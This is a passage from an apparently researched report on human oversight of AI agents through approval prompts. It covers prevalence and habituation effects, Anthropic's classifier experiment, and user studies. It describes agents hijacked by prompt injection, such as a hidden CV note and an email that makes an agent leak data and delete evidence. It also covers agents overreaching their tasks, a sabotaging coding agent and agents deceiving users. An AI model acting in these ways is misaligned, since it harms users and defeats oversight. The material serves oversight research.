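where p is the base rate of harmful prompts, F is the cost of a needless denial, and M is the cost of a missed attack. With half the prompts harmful and equal costs, the threshold is 1. With one harmful prompt in 5,000 and equal costs, it rises to about 5.3, and the reviewer catches fewer than one attack in 1,000. To bring the threshold back to 1, a missed attack has to cost about 5,000 times as much as a needless denial. That may well be true of leaked contracts. But somebody who applied the threshold of 1 to 15,000 prompts a year would wrongly deny about 2,400 of them, or nearly ten every working day. Telling users to be more suspicious therefore has a high price, unless the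 prompt also makes harmful requests easier to recognise, which raises d′.

How far the findings from search tasks apply to agent prompts depends partly on feedback. Caruso and colleagues review several tasks, including face matching and spotting road hazards, in which people became less willing to report a target when targets were rare, but only if they were told whether each answer was right. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* tested novices and experts on telling cancerous blood cells from normal ones, and found the same dependence on feedback in both groups. In some classification tasks without feedback, people did the opposite and counted more and more cases as targets.

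Agent users may be subject to the effect too, because they get lopsided feedback even though nobody marks their answers. After a harmless approval, the work gets done, while a successful theft of files may leave no visible trace. Users therefore keep seeing that they were right to approve and seldom learn that they were wrong, which should push the threshold up. This is an inference from other tasks and is worth testing directly on agent users.

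Harmful agent requests are probably also rarer than the targets in most of these experiments. In the studies that Caruso and colleagues pooled, low-prevalence targets appeared in 1% to 30% of trials. A baggage-screening game included rarer targets. Its players found illegal items 92% of the time when the item appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of the time when it appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The research paper, *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), describes a close logarithmic relationship between how often an item appeared and how often players found it. These figures are for individual types of item, and the game had 78 illegal types, so they apply most directly to a user who knows about several kinds of attack and meets an unusual one.

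### When it makes sense not to read

Someone with perfect attention and a well-chosen threshold might still decide not to read the prompts. In 2009 Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued that users who ignore security advice are often acting rationally, because following it would take more time than preventing the attacks is worth.

A hypothetical example shows how this could apply to agents. Suppose a user sees 60 prompts a day on 250 working days, or 15,000 a year. At 10 seconds each, reading them all takes about 42 hours. Suppose also that one prompt in 5,000 is harmful, or three a year, and that reading raises the user's chance of catching each one from 10% to 60%. The user then catches an average of 1.8 harmful prompts a year instead of 0.3, which works out to about 28 hours of reading for each additional one caught.

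This result doesn't depend on the number of prompts. The reading time needed for each extra catch is the time per prompt divided by the product of the base rate and the improvement in the catch rate. Here that is 10 seconds ÷ (1/5,000 × 0.5), or 100,000 seconds, which is about 28 hours. That figure is the same for a user who sees 6 prompts a day as for one who sees 60, as long as the same proportion is harmful. Users gain from fewer prompts only if the ones removed are mostly harmless.

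Whether 28 hours of reading is too much depends on how much damage it would prevent. Reading isn't worth it if the typical harmful action deletes a folder that the user can restore in ten minutes, but it clearly is if the action sends a client's contracts to a thief. An employee who skips the prompts also saves their own time while the employer or the client bears most of the loss, so skipping can make sense for the employee and still be a bad choice overall.

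The calculation also treats every prompt alike, which a sensible user wouldn't do. A user can recognize a routine request, such as one to run the tests, in a second and save the ten seconds for requests to send, pay or delete. This is better than reading everything or nothing, but the user has to sort the prompts at a glance. Habituation makes that harder, especially if the prompts all look the same.

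Diligent reading still leaves most of the yearly risk in place. With three harmful prompts and a 60% catch rate, the chance of stopping all three is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%, if the catches are independent. The 42 hours of reading therefore reduce the chance that at least one gets through from 99.9% to 78%. To bring that chance below 10%, the user would need to catch more than 96% of harmful prompts. A user who does all this reading and still suffers a breach could fairly conclude that the effort was wasted, even though it prevented some attacks.

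### Remedies and what they can fix

Researchers have tried several remedies, mostly on browser warnings and visual search. Few of the tests ran long enough to show whether the benefits last with regular use.

| Remedy | Cause it addresses | How long the effect lasted in tests |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the prompt's appearance | Habituation | Still present after three weeks |
| A break from prompts | Habituation | Partial recovery by the next day |
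| A distinct look or gesture for serious prompts | Habituation carried over from routine prompts | Seen within one short online session; later field experiments agree |
| Highlighting the decisive field | Habituation | Single sessions only |
| A forced delay before the user can answer | Habituation and the hasty answers that rarity encourages | Single sessions only |
| Planted harmful cases with feedback | Rarity | Carried over into the next block of trials |
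| Fewer harmless prompts | Rarity and the cost of reading | Follows from the arithmetic while the base rate stays higher |

Changing a prompt's appearance has the best evidence, but it only slows the decline in attention. From eye-tracking data, Vance and colleagues (2018) estimate that each repetition within a day reduced the number of times people's eyes stopped on an unchanging warning by 0.31. For changing warnings, the reduction works out at 0.20. Across the whole week, changing warnings lost attention only about a fifth more slowly. The field experiment used 16 versions of the dialog, with a new set of four introduced every four days. A product that copied this would need a steady supply of new designs, none of which would add information about the action.

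Some evidence also supports changing the position of the buttons. In a laboratory study by Brustoloni and Villamarín-Salomón (2007), people ignored a warning less often in risky situations when its option buttons appeared in random order.

Highlighting deals with a more specific problem, that people stop noticing what a familiar dialog contains. In a 2013 study, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues showed online workers the same dialog many times in quick succession and then changed its contents. Only 14% noticed immediately, according to a summary by Vance and colleagues. A 2014 follow-up found that showing the dialog more often cut the share who noticed to a third. When an agent asks to send mail, the dialog needs to highlight the recipient's address, since the rest looks the same whether the address belongs to a colleague or a thief. But a highlight that appears every time can also become familiar,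 so it would be better to show it only when the address is new.

A forced delay gives the user time to look. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* explains that some misses happen because people fall into a rhythm of answering "nothing there" and reply before they have finished looking. Caruso and colleagues cite an experiment by Rich and colleagues in which delaying the answer reduced the shift in the criterion. But a delay also adds to the time that prompts already take. Three seconds on each of 15,000 prompts a year would add 12.5 hours of waiting, and the user could spend that time looking at another window.

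An organisation can counter rarity by making harmful cases seem more common than they are. Wolfe and colleagues mixed short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, into long stretches with rare targets and no feedback. People carried the lower threshold from the bursts into the stretches that followed. In the example above, an employer could raise the share of harmful-looking prompts from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 100 by planting about 150 fake attacks a year, less than one per working day. In medicine, however, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting test cases among mammograms did not improve detection over having two people read each one. Fake attacks may also teach users to spot only the kinds of attack that were planted.

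Falsely telling people that they have missed targets also makes them more suspicious. Caruso and colleagues report that when Kunar and colleagues exaggerated the misses in a simulated mammography task, participants became too ready to report cancer. Using false feedback in an agent product would mean lying to users, and would also provoke more of the needless denials that make people want to switch the prompts off.

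Removing harmless prompts reduces the time users spend reading. None of these dialog designs does that, and several increase it. If the harness could approve nine-tenths of the 15,000 prompts without asking and still show all three harmful ones, the share of harmful prompts would rise to 1 in 500. The user would read for about four hours a year, and each extra catch would take 2.8 hours instead of 28. But the filter has to be accurate. If it also approved one of the three harmful actions, a user with a 60% catch rate would stop an average of 1.2 a year instead of 1.8.

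## How often developers catch a dangerous command among routine ones

Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts in March 2026, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026). In August they approved 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which announced that a classifier model would by default review the agent's actions in place of the user and decide whether to block them. Anthropic accepts that most prompts probably concern safe commands, but argues that such a high rate suggests many users approve them by reflex.

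They may well do so, but the approval rate can't show it, for the same reason that a click-through rate can't. Let q be the base rate, d the catch rate, and f the false refusal rate, meaning the share of harmless requests that users deny. Then

approval rate = 1 − qd − (1 − q)f.

If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful and users deny 3% of the harmless ones, the overall approval rate is 97.0% if they catch none of the harmful prompts and 96.9% if they catch all of them. Changes in what agents ask for could easily hide a difference that small.

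The rise in the approval rate from 93% to 97% is just as hard to interpret. Dangerous commands are so rare that nearly all of the rise must come from users approving a larger share of harmless requests. Users might have been reading the prompts less, or newer models might have proposed fewer commands that users didn't want. Anthropic also introduced the classifier as an option in March, so the people still answering prompts in August were a different group.

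Anthropic's other comparison is more informative. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of individual permission requests, so they are evidently willing to reject what the agent proposes. But a plan contains many choices about how to do a job, and someone who rejects a plan may want a different approach. A request to run the test suite gives the user much less to disagree with, so even a careful reader would reject far more plans than commands.

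Developers' own accounts are better evidence that some approvals get little attention. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, 79% of whom used Claude Code. When asked about seven types of action, 64% said they "often" or "very often" approved at least one type without close review. The share was 36% for access to the internet or outside services and 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files.

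Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were about as likely as the others to often approve at least one type of action without close review (61% compared with 67%, a gap that could easily be chance). Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to do so (70%) than those who didn't (43%), and the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents. The sample wasn't representative, and the developers were describing their own habits. Some of the approvals may also have been sensible, since a familiar request in a disposable test project needs little review.

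*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 practitioners and a survey of another 115. Participants varied their scrutiny with their trust in the agent, the importance of the task, time pressure and the possible consequences. The researchers warn tool makers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may reflect fatigue. But neither the interviews nor the survey measured how many dangerous requests people approve. Measuring that requires showing people a dangerous request and recording their answers.

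### The test with 1,053 people

Anthropic's August article describes such an experiment. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 testers, who were told they were taking part in a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study rather than on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it never ran anything dangerous.

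The testers denied the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic also ran its classifier on the same commands, and the classifier blocked 937, or 89.0%. It blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers denied only 6 that it allowed. The other entries in the table are calculated from these figures by subtraction.

| | Tester denied | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
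| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

With this many testers, chance is a minor concern. The margin of error on the 13.6% is about two percentage points either way.

The table also shows that the testers would have added little to the classifier. If either could stop a command, the two together would have blocked 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. The testers caught only 6 of the classifier's 116 misses, but at their overall catch rate they would have caught about 16. The commands that got past the classifier were probably harder for people to recognise too. The 89.6% is based on people seeing every prompt. Someone who saw only a few doubtful requests a day might catch more of them.

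Anthropic did not report how often the testers denied harmless commands. This matters for the comparison because a reviewer who blocked everything would have scored 100% on this test. In March, Anthropic reported that an earlier version of the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions requested by agents at the company. There is no equivalent figure for the testers, so the experiment shows that the testers missed most of the dangerous commands, but not how well they could tell dangerous commands from harmless ones.

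### The fall from 17% to 5%

The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat, so the later commands were probably not harder to recognise.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17% and 5% catch rates come from different people. The decline looks like habituation, but the people who got through 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start. Suppose 17% of testers read every prompt and catch every dangerous command, while the rest read nothing. If the careful testers work slowly, they might make up only 5% of those who reach the fiftieth prompt. The catch rate would then fall from 17% to 5% without anyone becoming less attentive.

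Experimenters could separate the two explanations by randomly assigning each tester to see the dangerous command as, say, the tenth or the sixtieth prompt, and making sure that everyone completed at least sixty. Any difference in catch rates would then come from the prompts people had already seen. Anthropic doesn't explain in its article how it chose the command's position or whether sessions had a fixed length.

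In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tracked 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' pull requests, which are proposed changes to a software project. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Approval rates rose for 52% of reviewers and fell for 28%. Reviewers also left fewer comments on the code, and those whose approval rates rose most tended to cut their comments most.

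That is good evidence that individual reviewers changed, but the change took place over months and involved a slower kind of decision than an approval prompt. Yu and colleagues also had no measure of whether the agents' code was getting better, so the reviewers may have been right to approve more of it. Anthropic knew which commands in its experiment were dangerous, but it tested each person only once, so it couldn't measure how individuals changed over time.

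Habituation experiments on security dialogs make it plausible that testers got somewhat worse at catching dangerous commands during a session. But that decline can't explain most of the failure, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. If repetition is the main cause, much of it must have happened before the study, during months of clicking through similar prompts at work. The testers may also not have expected anything dangerous in a coding study.

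### How far the result applies to real work

Anthropic published the experiment to support a decision to stop showing most of these prompts by default. It designed the study, chose the commands and sells the product that did well. It doesn't appear to have released a fuller account that lists the commands, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment. Coverage such as Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026) relies on the company's numbers.

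The participants' level of experience is also unclear. They are described as "paid professional testers" in the article's text but as "paid developers" in the chart caption, which Willison (2026) quotes in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. A professional software tester may know much less about shell commands than a developer. Simon Willison, a programmer who has long warned about prompt injection, nevertheless found the main conclusion easy to accept, because people asked to click "OK" every few steps won't behave safely. He noted that the classifier would still have let 11% of the commands through. He worries more about prompt injection than about accidental damage, and wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about how well auto mode resists it.

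As in the laboratory studies of browser warnings, the setting probably made the testers less careful than they would be at work, although some may have been more careful because they knew they were being evaluated. The net effect is hard to estimate, but only a very large one would change the comparison. Even if people caught three times as many dangerous commands in their own projects, their catch rate would be 41%, less than half the classifier's.

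The choice of commands, by contrast, probably made the testers' job easier. A clearly dangerous command in an unrelated session should look out of place to anyone who reads it. But a hijacked agent's earlier steps may make its harmful command look like part of the job, and an attacker can also choose a command that doesn't look dangerous. Developers might therefore catch an even smaller share of real attacks than the testers did of planted commands.

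The classifier's 89% also depends on the commands being obvious. In March, Anthropic reported that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) have since tested it on deliberately ambiguous requests in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. A person who knows what they meant by "clean up the old branches" has an advantage in such cases, but the experiment gave them no chance to use it.

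The closest independent evidence comes from *Coding With "Enemy"*, a study in which more than 100 developers built software with an agent that had a hidden harmful task. According to RDEL's *How well can developers detect sabotage from an AI coding agent?*, 83 of the 88 sessions without a second model watching for trouble ended with the malicious code in the project. The developers had to find the attack in code, which is harder than recognising a dangerous command in a prompt.

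The 13.6% average is also a poor guide to how likely any particular developer is to notice a dangerous command. Each tester saw only one, so the results are consistent with everyone having about a one-in-seven chance of noticing, or with one person in seven reading everything and the rest reading nothing. The difference matters to someone deciding whether to give up manual approval. Anthropic itself wrote in March that switching to the classifier is "arguably a regression" for a person who carefully checks every action.

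Developers may find it hard to tell when they have missed a fault. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched 36 participants supervise a coding agent that sometimes introduced faults. Participants readily identified the faulty output when a fault caused a visible failure, but otherwise they often missed the fault and remained highly confident.

### What people catch when they expect danger

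Two other sources help show whether people miss dangerous requests because they can't recognise them or because they aren't looking for them. Both also include some information on false refusals.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 unpaid volunteers to approve or deny an agent's requests in email, document and purchasing tasks. Each person made 12 decisions, and half of the requests were harmful. The 20 people who saw a conventional prompt with a short description of the action denied 54 of 120 harmful requests (45.0%) and 10 of 120 harmless ones (8.3%). They took a median of 16 seconds per decision, so most were probably reading. Many of their mistakes were hard to avoid, because two-thirds of the harmful requests looked harmless unless the reviewer knew what the agent had done earlier.

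The other source is a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. In scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, the game's developer analysed more than 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions. About 34% of the commands were threats, and the average player caught two-thirds of them.

| Test | Share of requests that were harmful | Catch rate | Harmless requests denied |
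|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | One prompt per session | 13.6% | Not published |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 50% | 45.0% | 8.3% |
| scalex.dev's game | About 34% | About 66% | 43–59% for three commands that players often blocked |

The tests differ in too many ways for the table to isolate the effect of rarity. In the game, players caught 88.3% of the obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes everything on the computer. That is roughly the classifier's score in Anthropic's experiment, where human testers caught only 13.6% of the commands that the company considered clearly dangerous. The commands weren't the same, and people who choose to play a security game may know more than average. Still, a gap this large suggests that many developers can recognise such a command when they are looking for one, and that most of the testers weren't looking.

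The testers in Anthropic's experiment may have missed dangerous commands because they didn't read the prompts, or because they read them but needed stronger evidence before objecting. In the signal detection model from the previous section, the results for Hossain and colleagues' conventional prompt correspond to a sensitivity of about 1.3 and a threshold of about 1.4. If the same people raised their threshold to about 2.4 because they thought harmful requests were rare, they would catch only 13.6% of harmful requests and deny just under 1% of harmless ones. A catch rate as low as the one in Anthropic's experiment is therefore possible even if everyone reads every prompt. But that sensitivity was measured mostly on requests whose danger was hidden. Clearly dangerous commands should be much easier to tell apart from harmless ones, so it is more likely that many testers never took in what the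 prompt said.

The game also gives some evidence of decline over time. Its developer grouped players by how many commands they completed before plotting the miss rate, which reduces the risk of comparing careful players early on with hasty ones later. In every group, players improved over the first few commands and got worse towards the end. However, the miss rate rose at the end of short runs as well as long ones, which fits the developer's other explanation, that players rushed as the clock ran out.

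Players caught obvious threats at a high rate, but they also blocked many safe commands. They blocked a command to delete a folder of build output 45% of the time, although developers routinely clear such folders before a new build. They blocked a command to free up a network port 43% of the time, and one that set an internal source for software packages 59% of the time. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands. A player loses a few points for a wrong refusal in a short game, but a developer who was that suspicious all day would keep stopping the agent from doing the work they had asked for.

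## How well ordinary users judge what an agent asks to do

Many people who use agents can't read a shell command, so studies of developers are a poor guide to how they handle approval prompts. In August 2026 Yan had 113 American adults from outside the software industry supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day. The assistant organized their inbox and calendar in the morning, got them to the airport in the afternoon and finished their travel plans in the evening. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for these tasks and seven were overreach, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants saw each action described in plain language, with the amount, recipient or data involved, and could click an icon to see the tool's technical name.

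Yan compared three ways of deciding what the assistant could do. One group of 34 people allowed or denied every action. For a second group of 44, a model had screened the actions in advance. It let eight run automatically and left the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. The remaining 35 people first wrote standing rules telling the assistant to go ahead automatically, ask first, or never act for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and accessing private information.

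People who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach and allowed 94.1% of the necessary actions. The share of overreach blocked was 53.9% with model screening and 39.6% (97 of 245 actions) with standing rules. The model passed every case of overreach on to the participants, so the 53.9% also measures how often people caught it.

### Which requests people approved

The approval rate depended heavily on the action. The last column of the table covers only people whose own rule made the assistant ask.

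| Overreach action | Decided on every action | Model screening | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2% | 84.1% | 100.0% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35.3% | 50.0% | 61.3% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35.3% | 36.4% | 58.6% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3% | 40.9% | 65.2% |
| Read private messages | 35.3% | 43.2% | 73.9% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32.4% | 38.6% | 61.3% |
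| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 20.6% | 29.5% | 48.4% |

Without the call to the airport, the first group's average catch rate would have been considerably higher, at 67.6%. Probably few people saw harm in confirming a flight they were about to take, whereas a public post about the trip would reveal to strangers that they were away from home.

Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. Yan counted anything outside the assigned tasks as overreach, but someone offered $12 travel insurance may decide they want it. The study also included no attacker and no requests with a hidden purpose. An attacker would do best to imitate the airport call, with a request that costs nothing and seems to help with the task. People might therefore catch real attacks less often than they caught overreach in the study. But they might be stricter with their own money and messages, which were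 not at stake in the simulation.

### Rules that put off the decision

Standing rules could have given the best protection, because a "never" rule blocks an action without relying on anyone's attention, but people rarely chose "never". Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Sixteen of the 35 participants chose "ask" for all four kinds of action. As a result, 199 of the 245 cases of overreach led to a prompt, and participants approved 133 of those prompts (66.8%). Another 15 cases ran automatically under "allow" rules, and "never" rules blocked the remaining 31.

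The rules on private information show the downside of this. Both actions in that category were overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked them without interfering with the day's tasks. Yet of the 35 people, 23 chose "ask" and only ten chose "never". If all of them had chosen "never", the group would have blocked 54.3% of all overreach instead of 39.6%. But they had to choose before they knew what the assistant would do, and an assistant may sometimes have a good reason to read someone's messages. "Never" rules for other kinds of action blocked 11 necessary actions.

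The rule writers approved 66.8% of the overreach they saw, while people who decided on every action approved only 40.3%. This difference is harder to explain. The most cautious people may have chosen "never", which would leave more permissive people answering the prompts. That can't be the whole explanation, because 60.4% of all overreach in the rule writers' group went ahead, even counting what the "never" rules blocked. Perhaps participants took each prompt as a sign that their rules were working and felt less need to examine the request. Yan didn't collect their reasons, so this is only a guess.

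Some people also approved things they had earlier rejected. Before the simulated day, participants answered questions about what an assistant should be allowed to do. The rule writers later saw 56 prompts for kinds of overreach they had said should never be allowed, and they approved 24 of them. Yet they felt about as much in control as the other two groups. Measuring a product's safety by asking users whether they felt in control would have missed this problem.

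The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but they saved little time over such a short day. Participants who used rules took 129 seconds, including the time spent writing them, while those who decided on every action took 142 seconds. The difference could easily be chance. The saving should grow with longer use, because people write the rules only once.

There is reasonably strong evidence that rule writers blocked less overreach than people who decided on every action. The adjusted gap was 20 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). The 14.5-point gap between rule writers and model screening was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

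Yan assigned people to groups at random at first, then put all later recruits in the rules group, where they made up 19 of the 35 participants. The later recruits didn't create the gap between the rules group and the first group, which was 25 points among people recruited before the change. However, the three groups had 34, 44 and 16 people at that point, a more uneven split than equal random assignment would normally produce. If more people gave up on the version that made them write rules, those who finished it may have been unusual. Yan registered the analysis plan in advance but was the study's only author. Other researchers should repeat the study before anyone relies on the size of the gap.

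Standing rules might also work less well in a real product, where software would have to decide which rule covers each tool. Yan built a program that uses a model to make this decision from the tools' descriptions, and compared its results with three people's judgments on 120 tools. In a simulation of "never" rules, the program failed to stop 14% of the tools that belonged to a blocked category. The user study avoided such errors because Yan had checked every action's category by hand.

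### Why they caught more than the developers

The 59.6% catch rate among Yan's participants is more than four times the 13.6% that Anthropic found among its paid testers. The number of prompts explains little of this gap. Yan's participants saw far fewer than many of the testers did, but the testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

Rarity could explain much more of the difference, since seven of Yan's 18 actions were overreach, while each tester saw only one dangerous command. In the signal detection model used earlier, the results for people who decided on every action correspond to a sensitivity of about 1.8 and a threshold of about 1.6. If only 5% of their prompts had been overreach, and they had raised their threshold as much as that change justified, their catch rate would have fallen to roughly the testers' level.

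But Yan's data give some reason to doubt that people adjust so readily. With model screening, seven of the ten prompts concerned overreach, and participants knew that the assistant would ask when it was unsure. If they had adjusted fully to that higher share, they would have caught about 83%. They caught 53.9%, slightly less than people who saw all 18 actions. Ten prompts may be too few to learn how common overreach is, particularly without being told which answers were right. If people arrive expecting the assistant to be helpful, a high share of bad requests may also not be enough to make them lower their threshold.

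People's understanding of their task may matter more. Yan told participants that their job was to make decisions as the assistant acted, "like supervising a new assistant," and gave them no other work. Anthropic's testers believed they were in a coding study, so the prompts interrupted what they took to be the real task.

Plain wording is the explanation with the least evidence. "Read your private messages" is much easier to judge than a line of shell code, so the wording probably makes some difference. But every group in Yan's study saw the same plain descriptions, and Anthropic's testers all saw commands, so neither study shows how much the wording helped. Researchers could measure this by showing two groups the same actions at the same frequency, described in plain sentences to one group and as commands to the other. Experiments on other tasks support the effects of rarity and repetition,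 but these two studies don't show how much either contributed to the gap.

### Watching an agent work

Some products have the user watch the agent and step in when something looks wrong. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested this on websites with dark patterns, designs that manipulate visitors into choices they might not otherwise make. On one site, the box for agreeing to data sharing was already ticked, and another made optional registration look compulsory. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and oversaw eight recordings of Operator, OpenAI's browser agent. They could pause a recording, approve by letting it continue, or skip the task if they disagreed with the agent's actions. The researchers did not tell them that the study was about manipulation.

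The paper reports that oversight reduced susceptibility in 14 of the 16 tasks, but its results table shows an improvement in ten, no change in four and a decline in two. On average across the tasks, people avoided the manipulation 72% of the time on their own and 85% of the time when overseeing the agent.

Much of the 85% may be due to Operator. In an earlier phase without human overseers, it avoided 11 of the 16 dark patterns by itself and stopped to ask the user about the other five. On those five, people overseeing the agent avoided the manipulation an average of 54% of the time, compared with 33% when working alone. Only about ten to twelve people did each task in each condition, so the figures for single tasks are very uncertain.

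People often avoided a trap without recognising it, because they stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. That is a sensible way to supervise an agent, but every site in the experiment contained a trap, so the results don't show how often such caution would stop an agent that was doing nothing wrong.

Overseeing the agent also seems to have narrowed people's attention. They said they had noticed no manipulation in 66% of the tasks they oversaw, compared with 59% of those they did themselves. Tang and colleagues call this attentional tunnelling, in which people follow the agent's path and stop looking at the rest of the page. One participant said of the products on a shopping site, "I did not even see other ones." The screen showed the agent's written plan beside its live actions, and eight people described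 switching between them. Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent had made a choice, including one who assumed it had picked the cheapest product.

### Checks that don't reveal the fault

Dissanayake and colleagues watched 36 people with at least basic Python skills supervise a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but broke one of the written requirements. Participants fixed 28 of these 71 hidden faults (39%), although the researchers had warned them that the checks covered only basic functions.

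In 65 of the other 71 tasks, participants did something beyond the compulsory check, such as running the code again or asking the agent to look over its work. But they tested a risk connected with the requirements in only 40 tasks, and the test produced evidence that could reveal the fault in 35. In five of those 35, they overlooked what the evidence meant.

In one task, a reasonable check could miss the agent's mistake. The agent had to calculate a customer's balance from approved, refunded and cancelled charges, but its code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal this. Participants had to either read the code and find the mistake, or enter a charge and an equal refund and notice that the balance wasn't zero.

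Participants rated their confidence at least four out of five in 34 of the 43 failures for which they gave a rating. Those who found the fault spent almost twice as long on the task as those who missed it (10.8 minutes compared with 5.8). Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden faults and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. This suggests that people who use agents a lot don't necessarily become better at supervising them.

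Learning that they had missed something seemed to help participants. They fixed 28% of hidden faults in the first half of the study and 51% in the second, after they had seen their results. They made extra checks about as often as before, but chose better ones. An obvious failure just before a hidden fault may also have made people more careful. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came immediately after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had completed a task correctly in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so it is only weak evidence of how quickly caution fades.

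A user who answers approval prompts can make the same kind of mistake. Someone asked to approve an email to a client might open the details, see a familiar company name and click "Allow" without checking whether the address belongs to the client. Opening the details feels like checking the request, but the user still doesn't know whether it is safe.

### When the agent deceives its own user

The assistant in Yan's simulation described its overreach honestly, but a hijacked agent can mislead its user about what it has done or why. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, tested how often people notice when this happens. They recruited 303 people online, most of whom used AI every day or frequently, and gave each person three of nine tasks. In every task, an attack had already compromised the agent. For example, a hidden note in a CV changed an agent's ranking of job candidates, and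 a malicious email made an agent send out private information and delete the evidence. An AI travel agent raised the displayed price of one option to push the user towards another.

All participants were warned about the risks. One group saw a notice at the start, another saw a small reminder beside every answer, and a third had to dismiss an alert whenever the agent produced suspicious output. Afterwards, the researchers asked them whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" answers.

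| Warning | Noticed something unusual |
|---|---|
| Notice at the start | 8.6% |
| Reminder beside every answer | 20.0% |
| Alert that interrupted the task | 25.0% |

Even fewer correctly described the attack: 2.7% of those who saw only the opening notice. The study measured whether people noticed something wrong, not whether they would have refused a particular action, so these figures are not directly comparable with Yan's catch rates. In several tasks, users had little sign that anything was wrong unless they compared the agent's answer with the original documents.

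The alert helped most when people could check the answer easily. When the agent wrote a cover letter, 40% of those who received the alert noticed a problem, compared with 6.3% of those who had seen only the opening notice. For the email attack, the figures were 15% and 9.3%. In the experiment, the alert appeared when the output was suspicious. It may lack that advantage in a real product, which would first have to detect the deception.

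The warnings could also backfire. People who missed the attack often trusted the agent more afterwards, and one said that the alert had "improved my overall sense of safety." Participants who were sure beforehand that they could spot problems with AI noticed attacks about as often as those who were less sure (8.0% compared with 8.9%).

The comparison between warnings is less trustworthy than the low detection rates. Li and colleagues describe random groups of 101, 103 and 99 people in their method, but their results tables list 183, 60 and 60. The percentages for individual tasks fit the smaller groups better. If those sizes are correct, the difference between the reminder and the alert could easily be chance. The paper also claims that technical experts were more vulnerable than other users, but that difference could easily be chance too. With the opening notice, 6.8% of the experts and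 9.6% of the others noticed something, a difference of only a few people.

These participants had no reason to suspect the agent, but people also struggle when they know they are looking for a deceptive one. In *RogueAI* (2026), players questioned AI agents to identify which was deceptive. They succeeded in 235 of 415 sessions (56.6%), while guessing would have succeeded half the time. They did best in a scenario about an email breach, at 59.9%, but the differences between scenarios could be chance. Players who asked more questions did not do consistently better, possibly because the useful clues came early or because the players didn't know what to ask.

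## What the prompt leaves out, even for a careful reader

A person who reads every approval prompt can still let a harmful action through, because the prompt may omit the information that would reveal the harm. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a coding agent to remove the files left over from the last build and recompile the program. The agent proposes the command "make clean && make". Make runs recipes from a project file called the Makefile, and "clean" is only the name of a recipe. In one project, that recipe deletes a folder of build files, which the second half of the command recreates, but in another it deletes the source code and the project's history. A prompt that displays the command looks the same in both projects.

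Reading the prompt more carefully doesn't help. In the signal detection model used earlier, the sensitivity for this pair of requests is zero, so a stricter reviewer would refuse both. The user could open the Makefile, but the recipe may call a script that calls another script, or run a compiled program that the user can't easily read. This problem is worst with shell commands because they can start other code whose behaviour appears nowhere in the request, whereas a request to edit a file directly contains the new text.

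### Evidence from 290 public reports

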